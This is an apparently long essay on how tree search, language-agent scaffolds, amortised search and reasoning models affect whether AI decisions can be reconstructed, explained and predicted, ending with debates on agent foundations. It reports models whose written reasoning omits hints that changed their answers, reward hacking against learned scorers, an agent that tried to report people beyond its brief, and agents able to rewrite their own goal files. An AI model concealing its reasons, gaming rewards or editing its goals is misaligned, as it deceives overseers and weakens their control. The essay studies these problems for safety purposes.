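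The comparison with people can fail because the words in the files don't always affect the model as they would affect a human reader. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely, in ways a reader could not have predicted from the strings. Later models don't have those faults, but a scaffold's designer can't list the faults that remain. A model might also shorten its notes until only another copy of the model could follow them.

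A language agent can act unexpectedly even when its goal is written in clear English. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle reported asking AutoGPT, an early language agent, to find people who were advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found them, then tried to report them to the British tax authority. An outsider who read the goal beforehand would have understood it but probably not predicted that the agent would try to report anyone.

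Goals written in readable files are also easy to edit, and the agent itself could edit them. With access to its own code, it could change a goal by rewriting a sentence, whereas changing a goal stored in a neural network would require working out which of billions of weights to alter. An auditor therefore needs a history of every change to the goal file and of who or what made it. Scaffolds may also become harder to understand because programmers tend to copy and extend the ones that get the most done, whether or not anyone can explain how they work.

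Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the model inside a language agent might have its own goals. They reply that the model isn't told that its outputs control an agent. They add that its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it could only pursue a long-term plan by writing the plan into the agent's readable memory. The point about memory is a good one, but in many agents the model is told that its outputs control an agent. In the web agents above, for example, Koh and colleagues' prompt tells GPT-4o to choose the next action on a web page.

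### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

If a model's stated reasons aren't what led to its answer, reading them could mislead an auditor more than having no reasons at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who added a leading remark to a question, for example that they thought the answer was B but were curious to hear the model's view. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote a plausible argument for the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

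Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini aren't very worried by this, because they say nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt and because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. On the first point, they underestimate how much leading text an agent encounters. Web pages contain a lot of it, and users often say what they expect to hear. A LATS reflection that attributes a failure to one approach is also leading text, and the scaffold passes it to the scorer.

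Later evidence also counts against the second reply. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a larger test, in which models that write long chains of reasoning answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but the problem evidently persisted after GPT-3.5.

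A scaffold solves part of this problem by controlling what passes from one call to the next. In the Game of 24, the code extracts the remaining numbers from one step and puts them in the next prompt, so the written numbers causally affect what follows. If somebody changed "4, 4, 10" to "4, 4, 11" between the two calls, the second call would work with 11.

Within a single call, nothing guarantees that the model's written reasoning determines its answer. GPT-4 may write that three numbers are too small and then rate them "impossible", but the rating could have come from something else in the prompt. An investigator could test this by replacing the written argument with a different one and letting the model finish. If the rating hardly ever changes, the argument had little effect on it. Splitting the work into smaller calls would force more of the reasoning through text that the code controls,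 but it would make the system slower and more expensive.

### When a larger search does worse

Many scaffolds for mathematics use beam search. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a typical version. The language model writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, a second model scores them, and the code keeps the best few and repeats the process for up to 20 steps. The scorer is usually a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps, or an outcome value model, which predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

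*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared search guided by each type of scorer with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions. Guided search did better with few samples, but it improved more slowly as the number of samples grew and eventually fell behind. Generating more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. The disadvantage was greater on harder problems, which are what people mainly use search for, and on problems unlike those the scorer had trained on.

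*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) found something similar on random samples of 100 problems from each of three collections. The search used $k$ partial solutions and $k$ candidates for each, so increasing $k$ increased both. Beam search continued to perform well on MATH. On the other two collections, which were outside the scorer's training, a version that scored each step began to get worse while the search was still quite small, at about $k = 5$ on OlympiadBench (25 candidates per round) and $k = 3$ on SciQA (9 candidates per round).

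The optimiser's curse explains some of this, since a larger search is more likely to find a step that the scorer overrates. Discarding partial solutions makes it worse. Suppose that at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the scorer's errors lead the code to drop every partial solution that could still succeed, however many it keeps. Over ten steps, a correct solution survives with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, and extra computing can't raise that limit. Now suppose that the model writes a correct solution in 2 per cent of its unguided attempts. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

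$$1 - 0.98^{\,n},$$

which passes 60 per cent at 46 attempts and reaches 87 per cent at 100. Repeated sampling wins eventually because it never throws anything away halfway through.

But someone or something still has to pick the one correct solution out of a hundred. If a learned scorer picks it, the same errors can come back at the end.

### Letting a program judge the result

For some tasks, an exact checker can choose among the candidate answers. In the Game of 24, a few lines of code can check that an expression uses each number once and equals 24, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's text is.

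Tests of computer programs are usually weaker than this. When LATS writes code, a language model also writes four tests, and the search uses the share of tests passed as its reward. The scaffold produces up to 40 candidate programs for each task. If all 40 were wrong and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the four tests, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one passed. An exact checker for the full specification would pass none of them. Even so, 83.8 per cent of LATS's final programs passed the benchmark's real tests when it used GPT-3.5.

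DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, has its output checked much more strictly. It searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. As in AlphaZero, a trained network suggests steps and guides the search. The system solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People could accept its proofs without trusting the network, because the checker rejects invalid steps and a bad suggestion can only waste time.

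The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean, and people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. If a translator had left out the condition that a number must be positive, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong problem. The proof also doesn't show why the search chose those steps. It may contain a strange intermediate result that turns out to be needed, and a mathematician can verify it line by line without knowing why the network suggested it.

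AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, applies the same idea to programs. Gemini models propose changes to code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system builds later prompts from versions that did well. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and the previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm recursively. Anyone can check the new formulas by multiplying them out.

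AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, but algebra can't prove that a scheduling rule is good. The evaluator measures how well the rule does on particular workloads, and a rule that does well on those could do badly on next year's. An evaluator that measures speed also won't detect a security flaw unless somebody has added a test for it.

### Applying the three tests

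If the log includes every prompt and reply, we can reconstruct the search of a scaffold with a learned scorer about as well as we can reconstruct AlphaZero's. Rerunning the model isn't a substitute for the log, because these scaffolds sample its replies at random. Reconstruction is less important with an exact checker, because a proof is valid even without a record of the search that found it.

The two kinds of system differ most in how well their decisions can be explained. If a web agent picks the wrong Toyota, its log includes reasons why that page looked promising, though some may be rationalisations. With AlphaProof, the rules of Lean completely and correctly explain why the checker accepted the proof, but not the thousands of earlier decisions about where to look. An outsider can learn no more about such decisions from AlphaProof's network than from AlphaZero's, and arguably less than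 from a scaffold that writes its reasons down.

The code gives some help in predicting the effects of a change. An outsider can predict that keeping one candidate per round will make the Game of 24 scaffold less reliable, and success did fall from 74 to 45 per cent. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 in the same search, success fell to 19 per cent, a figure that an outsider could not have predicted from the code. Small changes of wording can matter too. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes prompting a scorer to recheck its work over several rounds. The researchers had to use a different phrase each time ("Let me double check", then "Let's verify again") because repeating a phrase led the model to repeat its previous output.

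An exact checker allows one firm prediction about all such changes. Whatever model or prompt the engineers put into AlphaProof, Lean will still reject any purported proof of a false statement, assuming the checker has no bugs. The engineers would have to run the new version to learn whether it finds any proofs.

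## Does the search stay in the designed part as training improves?

As AlphaZero's policy gets better at predicting the search's visits, the search changes fewer decisions. A network that predicted every search perfectly could choose the same moves without running one. Researchers use the term "amortised search" for training a network to give directly the answer that a search would have found. The term comes from accounting, where a company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it uses it. Here, the engineers run a huge number of searches during training, and every later decision then takes little computation.

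Let $S(s)$ be the search's answer in position $s$ and $f_\theta(s)$ the network's. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise their average disagreement $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D\big(f_\theta(s),\, S(s)\big)\big].$$

The training formula includes the search's answer but not the tree that produced it. Training can therefore produce a network that reaches the right answers through any internal calculation, whether or not it resembles the search. To understand that calculation, an outsider has only the network's weights to study, not a readable tree.

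### Chess without a tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this could go in chess. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chance after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted winning chance.

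On Lichess, the largest network earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. In a tournament rated on the same scale as the games against programs, the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training data was rated 2,711. With a lead of 412 points, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91 per cent against the network. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation of Stockfish is still out of reach.

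The program also needed a search to finish its games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 per cent, so the network couldn't tell a mate in three from a mate in five, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans instead of completing one. The team had it consult Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent. Stockfish's search tracks the distance to mate, which the training target left out.

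A chess player can follow the line of play that Stockfish predicts and look for a flaw in it. The network's record is about 30 estimated chances of winning, one per legal move. The choice is easy to reconstruct, because the program plays the move with the highest estimate. But the record explains the choice much less than Stockfish's line does, because it contains no later positions. There is also no search length that an investigator could change to test its effect.

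### A search outside the model and one inside it

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two places to put the search. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model, trained on board games written as text, can work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning. In external search, ordinary code runs MCTS and calls the model for all three. In internal search, the model writes out a small search tree as text and then names its move, all in a single call. The team trained it to do this on minimax trees scored by Stockfish.

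External search raised the model's chess rating from 2,923 to 3,209 with 2,000 simulations per move. The first 100 simulations added 65 points. These ratings are estimates from games against Stockfish at various strengths, and the searching versions were too slow for the blitz games on which the scale is based. With internal search, the model played better as it wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep. In one position, the model initially favoured a move to d6, but after writing out the tree it found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move.

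The written tree looks like a search log, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen move follows from the values. In external search, the code carries the values up the tree and picks the move. In internal search, the model writes both the values and the final choice, and they may disagree. Suppose it writes that the opponent's possible replies to move A would leave the model with a 35 or 55 per cent chance of winning, while the replies to move B would leave it with 45 or 50. The opponent will choose the reply with the lower figure in each case, so B is better. If the model then names A, an outsider can tell that the choice didn't follow from the tree, but can't tell how the model made it.

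Schultz and colleagues found that the model wrote trees of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 positions. They could test whether the tree determines the move by changing one of the written values halfway through and checking whether the model chooses a different move.

### Later chess programs

Both projects date from 2024, and networks without search have improved since. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer built for Leela Chess Zero and trained on games that Leela had played with search. It reaches 2,374 when it plays the move its policy ranks highest, compared with 2,299 for the 270-million-parameter network on the same scale, and it uses less than a fiftieth of the computing. It reaches 2,466 when it checks the value of each legal move.

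The new network didn't make Leela's search redundant, though. It was nearly 300 points stronger than an older Leela network of similar size when both played without search, and it made the whole engine more than 100 points stronger with search. The two scales aren't quite comparable, but we would expect a smaller gain with search if the search had already been making up for some of the older network's mistakes.

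Several studies have now rated the same program with and without tree search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes an engine that its developers trained with limited computing power, and *CHSM8* (2026) includes figures for a small chess model called ChessLFM:

| Program | Without tree search | With tree search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations (Ruoss and colleagues) | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
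| Leela, 400 simulations (Ruoss and colleagues) | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |
| Language model, 2,000 simulations (Schultz and colleagues) | 2,923 | 3,209 | 286 |
| ChessLFM (*CHSM8*) | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |
| Self-play engine, 100,000 searches (*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The rows use different rating scales, so only the gain within each row means much. Searching also makes ChessLFM take about 30 times as long per move, and the last tenfold increase in the self-play engine's search added only 137 points.

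*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) seems to be only weak evidence that training can move search out of the designed part and into the network. It trained a network to predict future moves as well as the current one, and the network beat a program running 100 MCTS simulations by 542 points. But that program was only 111 points stronger than a plain move-predicting network, so its search was contributing little.

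*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) explains why training a network to copy a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. The visit counts it copies record how often the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a network playing without search is weaker and will reach different positions. When the Chessformer network fails a puzzle, the right move is its second choice 71 per cent of the time. A tree search would soon try that move, but a network without search just plays its first choice.

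The network fails more often on longer mates. It solves 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 92.6 per cent of mates in three, 77.2 per cent of mates in four and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. After the correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so the network seems to find that first move about three-quarters of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). This estimate is rough because the puzzles at each depth are different.

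Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play itself without search. The best version gained 17 points, give or take 8. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8 per cent of them, up from 93.9, but lost about 258 points of playing strength, so puzzle scores are a poor measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues avoid calling any of these networks "grandmaster" strength because nobody has tested them in games with classical, hours-long time limits. The ratings depend heavily on the opponents. The same 2024 network is rated 2,895 against people on Lichess, 2,299 against bots, and 2,505 in CHSM8's games against Stockfish.

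### Reasoning models explore in their own text

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. It often tries one approach, finds a mistake and starts again, and no scaffold controls when it backtracks. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behaviour can appear through reinforcement learning (training by reward).

For each question, the model writes 16 answers. Simple rules check whether the final answer is correct and whether the text has the required format. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training uses

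$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The format reward cancels out, the correct answers get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. The formula has no term for backtracking or considering alternatives, and a pointless detour in a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

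Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only in this way, checked its work and explored other solutions more as training went on. Its answers grew longer, and its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. A reader can see which approaches it abandoned, but there is no list of the options it never wrote down and no number showing why it preferred one approach to another.

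*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts, from DeepSeek's report, that the team tried two more explicit methods early in the project and gave them up. One was to score individual reasoning steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a trained scorer also led to reward hacking, in which the model gets high scores without doing the task well, and the scorer had to be retrained repeatedly.

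The other method was MCTS over tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The search needs a value model to judge unfinished text, and the team found a good one too hard to train. Without one, the model couldn't keep improving through its own searches as AlphaZero does. Text also gives a search far more options than chess does. If each chess position has 30 moves, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves. Three tokens may not finish a clause, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already $10^{15}$ possible sequences of that length.

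DeepSeek gave up designed search largely because it couldn't get a reliable learned evaluator. The same concern led it to use no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and to add rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since using them for longer risked reward hacking. This was one company's experience, and others have made search work. *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search back into the training of a small mathematics model and reported the best average results for a model of its size.

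### A network that learns to search a tree

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that reward alone can produce a search procedure in a simplified setting. An agent starts at the root of a hidden tree whose branching points all have the same number of branches. One of the endpoints is the goal. The agent sees only where it is and whether that is a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It can move down a branch or back up, and is rewarded only if it finds the goal. Trying the same action twice from the same place ends the attempt.

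Depth-first search is a sensible procedure. It follows a branch to its end, goes back to the last place with an untried branch, and continues from there. Yang and colleagues show how a tiny transformer can do this with two attention heads. One head looks up which branches the agent has already tried from its current position and makes the agent less likely to choose them again. The other detects dead ends and makes the agent more likely to go back.

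They then prove that training finds this mechanism if the agent trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep. On the smaller trees it learns to leave dead ends and avoid repeats, and on the larger ones it learns to back out of exhausted branches. The resulting policy also works on trees deeper than those used in training. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and training favours quick success, the agent learns to try those branches first.

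The weights that Yang and colleagues construct contain an interesting detail: the label for "goal" has no effect on the network's choices. It doesn't need one, because the attempt ends as soon as the agent arrives. The network searches very competently without representing what it is searching for, so nobody could retarget it by editing an internal goal. They would have to move the goal in the tree. (A learned preference for certain branches would then be out of date, like the old value network in the corridor.)

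This learned search is unusually easy to understand because the proof specifies what each attention head does. But the model is far from a real language model. Yang and colleagues fixed most of the attention weights at zero to make the mathematics manageable, and they chose the sequence of easy and harder trees.

### Which decisions has TreeFlex handed to the model?

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a practical system that falls between designed search and free reasoning. It keeps an explicit tree, but a language model decides how to move around it. The model works in two roles. As "Reflection", it reads the task and a short summary of every saved state, picks one state and writes an instruction for the next step. As "Execution", it is given only the path to that state, carries out the instruction, and either saves its progress or proposes an answer. Reflection can then accept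 the answer or continue from any saved state.

| Decision | Typical tree-search scaffold | TreeFlex |
|---|---|---|
| Which saved state to continue from | Code, using a fixed rule | Model |
| What to try there | Model, with a fixed prompt | Model, following an instruction it wrote |
| How promising each state is | Learned scorer gives a number | No score; the model reads the summaries |
| When to save a new state | Code, after each step | Model, unless it runs out of room |
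| When to accept an answer and stop | Code | Model, within a limit |
| Saving and restoring states | Code | Code |

The code also checks that the model's calls are valid, makes the model start from the root, and lets it choose a state at most ten times.

With a model of 4 billion parameters, TreeFlex answered 48.8 per cent of a set of difficult research questions after training. A plain agent that kept everything in one running history answered 41.5 per cent, and FoldAgent, which opens temporary branches for subtasks, answered 42.8 per cent. TreeFlex used much more computing, with about 30 searches and page reads per attempt against about 5 for the plain agent. The extra computing doesn't fully explain its higher score, because a majority vote over five attempts by the plain agent used 27 searches and page reads and reached only 44.0 per cent.

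These comparisons show that a trained model can manage a tree well enough for the tree to be useful. None of them includes a tree search with a fixed rule, so we can't tell from them whether the model chooses states better than MCTS would.

Training seems to have reduced searching on software bugs. The share of attempts in which the 9-billion-parameter model returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0 to 12.2 per cent, while the share of bugs it fixed rose from 51.1 to 54.9 per cent. Perhaps its first attempts had improved, so it needed to explore fewer alternatives, which would be amortisation inside a scaffold. But this was a single training run, and on the research questions the best version branched slightly more after training than before.

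An outsider with TreeFlex's log can reconstruct which state the model chose each time and the instruction it wrote for itself. They can't recompute the choice the way they could with AlphaZero, because TreeFlex has no selection rule. For the same reason, they would find it harder to predict the effect of raising the limit on the number of choices.

### Does training favour a hidden search?

The searches described so far run in code or in text. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might also produce a search inside the weights, because training tends to favour compact programs. A search with a simple objective is a compact way to specify complicated behaviour, since the weights don't have to store the right action for every situation.

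Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting a network's weights). Vendrov defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best, and points out that the shortest program is often extremely slow. For example, Bogosort is a very short program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different numbers.

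A network can do only a fixed amount of calculation in each pass, perhaps 50 steps in sequence. Any calculation it uses to compare candidates can't be used to make a better first judgement, so Vendrov expects training to produce large collections of heuristics more often than searches. Searching could still be the best use of the calculation in a randomly generated maze, where there may be no shortcut. The argument also doesn't rule out other goal-directed mechanisms, such as a thermostat's constant correction towards a target.

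John Wentworth objected to the definition. Wentworth defined a general search as a process that takes a description of a problem and returns a plan that solves it. On this view, listing candidates is the crude way to search, and more efficient searches break the problem into parts or use heuristics that work on many kinds of problem. Wentworth argued that such heuristics exist and that searches naturally call themselves on subproblems, and expected training to favour search for both reasons. Vendrov replied that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover any optimisation process, even the standard method of solving simultaneous equations, which computes the answer directly.

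Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Vendrov's argument seems stronger on the narrower question of whether a single pass compares many candidates, and the limited look-ahead in Leela's network fits it. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, which probably learns to imitate the results of a search rather than searching itself.

Reasoning models weaken the argument, however. They run the network again for every token, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens in one answer. The limit of 50 or so steps applies to each token, not to the whole answer, so the model has enough steps for a slow procedure such as trying one approach after another. That procedure then takes place at least partly in the text.

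Vendrov also questions whether readable programs are easier to predict. Consider the rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this takes 10 steps to get from 26 to 1, but 111 steps from 27. The rule is easy to understand, but reading it gives almost no indication of this difference. Vendrov suspects that a network full of heuristics might sometimes generalise more predictably than a short search with a brittle objective. Nobody has tested this on comparable systems, but it is a good reason not to assume that readable search code makes a program's behaviour easy to predict.

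### Can people still follow the reasoning?

We can inspect a search that takes place in text only while the text stays readable and reflects how the model reaches its answer. A reward for correct answers guarantees neither. DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the text easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. The reward also measures only the language, and the experiments with hints showed that fluent English can still leave out what changed an answer.

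OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports that the model's reasoning has become harder for people to monitor. Scaffolds rely on models like this one for suggestions and scores, so the change affects them too. The log of prompts and replies would be as complete as before, but the written reasons in it would be less reliable as explanations.

### Where designed search remains

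Designed search survives best where a program can work out the consequences of an action exactly and with little computation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Stockfish and Leela, which both use tree search, were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a standard list of chess engines. According to the paper, no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words. When Leela's developers had a much better network, they put it inside the search, and the combination won three online tournaments in fields that included Stockfish.

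Designed search also lets a user get a better decision by searching for longer, without retraining. This is most useful when errors in the evaluator can't spoil the final answer. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve can search for a long time because a program checks what they find, whereas DeepSeek had no comparable check on unfinished reasoning.

Programs that choose moves without searching usually still depend on search during training. The 2024 network learned from answers that Stockfish found by searching, and the Chessformer network learned from games in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. Monroe and colleagues found that the type of network guiding those searches hardly mattered, and concluded that the strength of the searching player mattered far more. As with AlphaZero's priors, we couldn't explain a particular choice by the trained network even from a complete log of those searches.

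## Would a better theory of rational agency help, or is studying working algorithms enough?

People wrote AlphaZero's search rule, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it, even though nobody can trace one of AlphaZero's priors back to the training searches that shaped it. Some AI safety researchers have hoped for a much more general theory of how any rational agent ought to reason and decide, while others doubt that it would help with real systems. Tree search is a good place to compare the two views, because it has decades of theory and working programs that people can test.

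### Highly reliable agent design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, was the main supporter of the general theory, which it called "highly reliable agent design". Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides the work into four topics. "Realistic world-models" is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. "Decision theory" is about how to choose when, for example, other agents can predict the choice. "Logical uncertainty" is about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but would take too long to work out. "Vingean reflection" is about how an agent can trust another agent that is too capable to simulate, perhaps its own successor.

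Logical uncertainty comes up in every chess game. The rules determine whether White can force a win after 29...Qf8, but nobody can carry out the deduction, so any estimate is a guess about a settled fact. A theory of logical uncertainty would describe what makes a set of such guesses reasonable.

The other topics hardly arise in chess. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who describes the programme as an attempt to do without convenient assumptions, such as the assumption that an agent and its environment affect each other only through simple, known channels. A chess program meets that assumption because it only exchanges moves with its opponent, but a web agent that can rewrite its own goal file does not.

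MIRI's supporters thought highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was the most important kind of technical safety research, but they gave different reasons. Issa Rice (riceissa, 2020) separates three of them in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*.

Deconfusion research aims to make us less confused about things like counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. It doesn't need to produce an exact theory. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that even a basic understanding would help with many problems at once, including deception and unstable goals.

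In the ground-up case, researchers would find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an agent from, and they would understand the agent's reasoning from the start. They wouldn't need machine learning in its current form. AlphaZero's tree search is a little like this because people designed it, but its networks are learned.

The prediction case is more ambitious because the theory has to predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody can read. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation. If $P(x)$ means that we can understand and predict in a satisfying way how agent $x$ will act, the ground-up case needs $P(x)$ to hold for only one agent ($\exists x\,P(x)$), while the prediction case needs it to hold for every agent ($\forall x\,P(x)$).

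riceissa thought that MIRI's staff mostly had the deconfusion and ground-up cases in mind, and that some critics were attacking the prediction case instead. John Wentworth, who wasn't on the staff, commented that prediction was what he was mainly working towards and that he expected it to be solvable.

### Three objections

Rohin Shah thinks an inexact theory can help with whatever it describes directly, but doubts that people can build much further on it. For example, the theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Programmers can build a search engine without thinking about logic gates, but only because the theory of logic gates and the layers built on top of it are almost exactly right. *Something like realism about rationality* breaks the argument into three premises: inexact theories are very hard to use two or more levels up, real artificial general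 intelligence will be at least two levels above MIRI's theories, and those theories will always be inexact. The levels run from the theory of agents to machine learning, then to the finished system.

One participant replied that engineers can plan for errors. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above them allow for failures. David Manheim thought the important question was whether people can calculate the accuracy lost between levels, rather than how many levels there are. Physicists can safely use Newton's laws in place of quantum theory because they can calculate this loss. Economists can't calculate it when they move from individual psychology to whole markets.

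Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, was more worried about how much computation a theory would need. His examples were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction makes predictions by considering every computer program that fits the data and giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI is an imaginary agent that uses those predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run either exactly, and Dewey wrote that neither seemed to have been applicable to real AI systems. He thought other descriptions of this kind might also need too much computation to be usable.

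Chess has had a theory like this for about a century. Let $V(s)$ be the result that the player to move can force from position $s$, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. Working backwards from finished games,

$$V(s) = \max_a\,\big[-V(s_a)\big].$$

This defines perfect play in one line, but chess has more than $10^{40}$ legal positions, so nobody can complete the calculation. Engineers still found the formula useful, because minimax search is the same calculation stopped early, with an evaluator supplying the missing values. The exact theory doesn't cover the evaluator's errors, which people most need to understand.

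Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, would settle for a similar arrangement if nothing better were ready in time. Researchers would prove that an impractical algorithm was safe, then argue from evidence that a practical one was about as safe. She compares the two algorithms to Q-learning, which learns the values of actions and has been proved to converge, and deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network and has no known proof of convergence. She would much prefer a proof that the practical algorithm itself is safe, or evidence of its safety as solid as the evidence for modern cryptography.

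Kosoy objects to the prediction case. She thinks that analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable, and cites Rice's theorem (named after Henry Gordon Rice, not Issa Rice). Under the theorem, no program can correctly answer a question such as "Will this code ever send an email?" for all possible code. If a program could, you could use it to find out whether any calculation finishes, by adding an instruction to send an email at the end and asking whether the email is ever sent. But Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another will finish.

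A value network isn't arbitrary code in this sense, because each pass finishes after a fixed number of steps. An investigator could in principle find every lost position that the network scores above 0.9 by checking every position, but there are more than $10^{40}$, which is too many to check in practice. Kosoy's remedy is to constrain how people design the agent, and a hand-written tree search is one such constraint. Wentworth's idea of prediction is also looser than the objection suggests. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

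### What the guarantee for UCT covers

UCT, the form of MCTS without a policy prior, comes from research on slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the best one so far against learning about the others. UCT treats the moves in each position like the machines, and selects the move with the highest

$$\bar{X}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{X}_a$ is the move's average result, $n_a$ its number of visits and $p$ the number of visits to the position. A neglected move's bonus keeps growing, so UCT always returns to it eventually. After a starting phase of $N_0$ simulations, UCT almost always follows the best branch, and its total loss from following worse ones grows only in proportion to $N_0 + \log n$ after $n$ simulations.

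The problem is the length of the starting phase. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos describe a tree with $D$ decisions in a row. At each one, the player can stop and take a known reward or continue. With $D=5$, the rewards for stopping are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the last decision is between rewards of 0 and 1. The best plan is to continue to the end, but until the search finds the final reward of 1, each further step seems to make the result worse.

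At each decision, going on has an average at least $1/D$ below the exit's reward until then. UCT can choose it only if its bonus makes up the difference:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge e^{\,n/(2D^2)}.$$

If $D=10$, giving one decision 5,000 visits takes at least $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, visits to the decision before it. The same relationship applies at each earlier decision, so the exponentials compound all the way back to the first. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a version with a larger bonus. Its starting phase grows at least as fast as $e^{e^D}$, which, ignoring constants, is about 500 million for $D=3$ and $10^{64}$ for $D=5$. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of result to AlphaGo's search.

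This history partly supports Shah. The theory of slot machines is exact, but the bonus in UCT assumes that results are independent and come from a fixed distribution. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* points out that results in a tree break this assumption, because the search keeps changing which positions it visits. The exact theory therefore lost its guarantee after moving up only one level. Manheim could also claim some support, since mathematicians then worked out how bad the loss could be.

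Neither result predicts much about a real program. UCT played Go well with far fewer simulations than the worst case requires, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that the worst-case analyses don't explain this success. The paper instead analyses a modified search, which explores at a fixed rate, on simple trees with a short winning line planted in them. This analysis is closer to what an engineer needs, though its setting is still far from Go.

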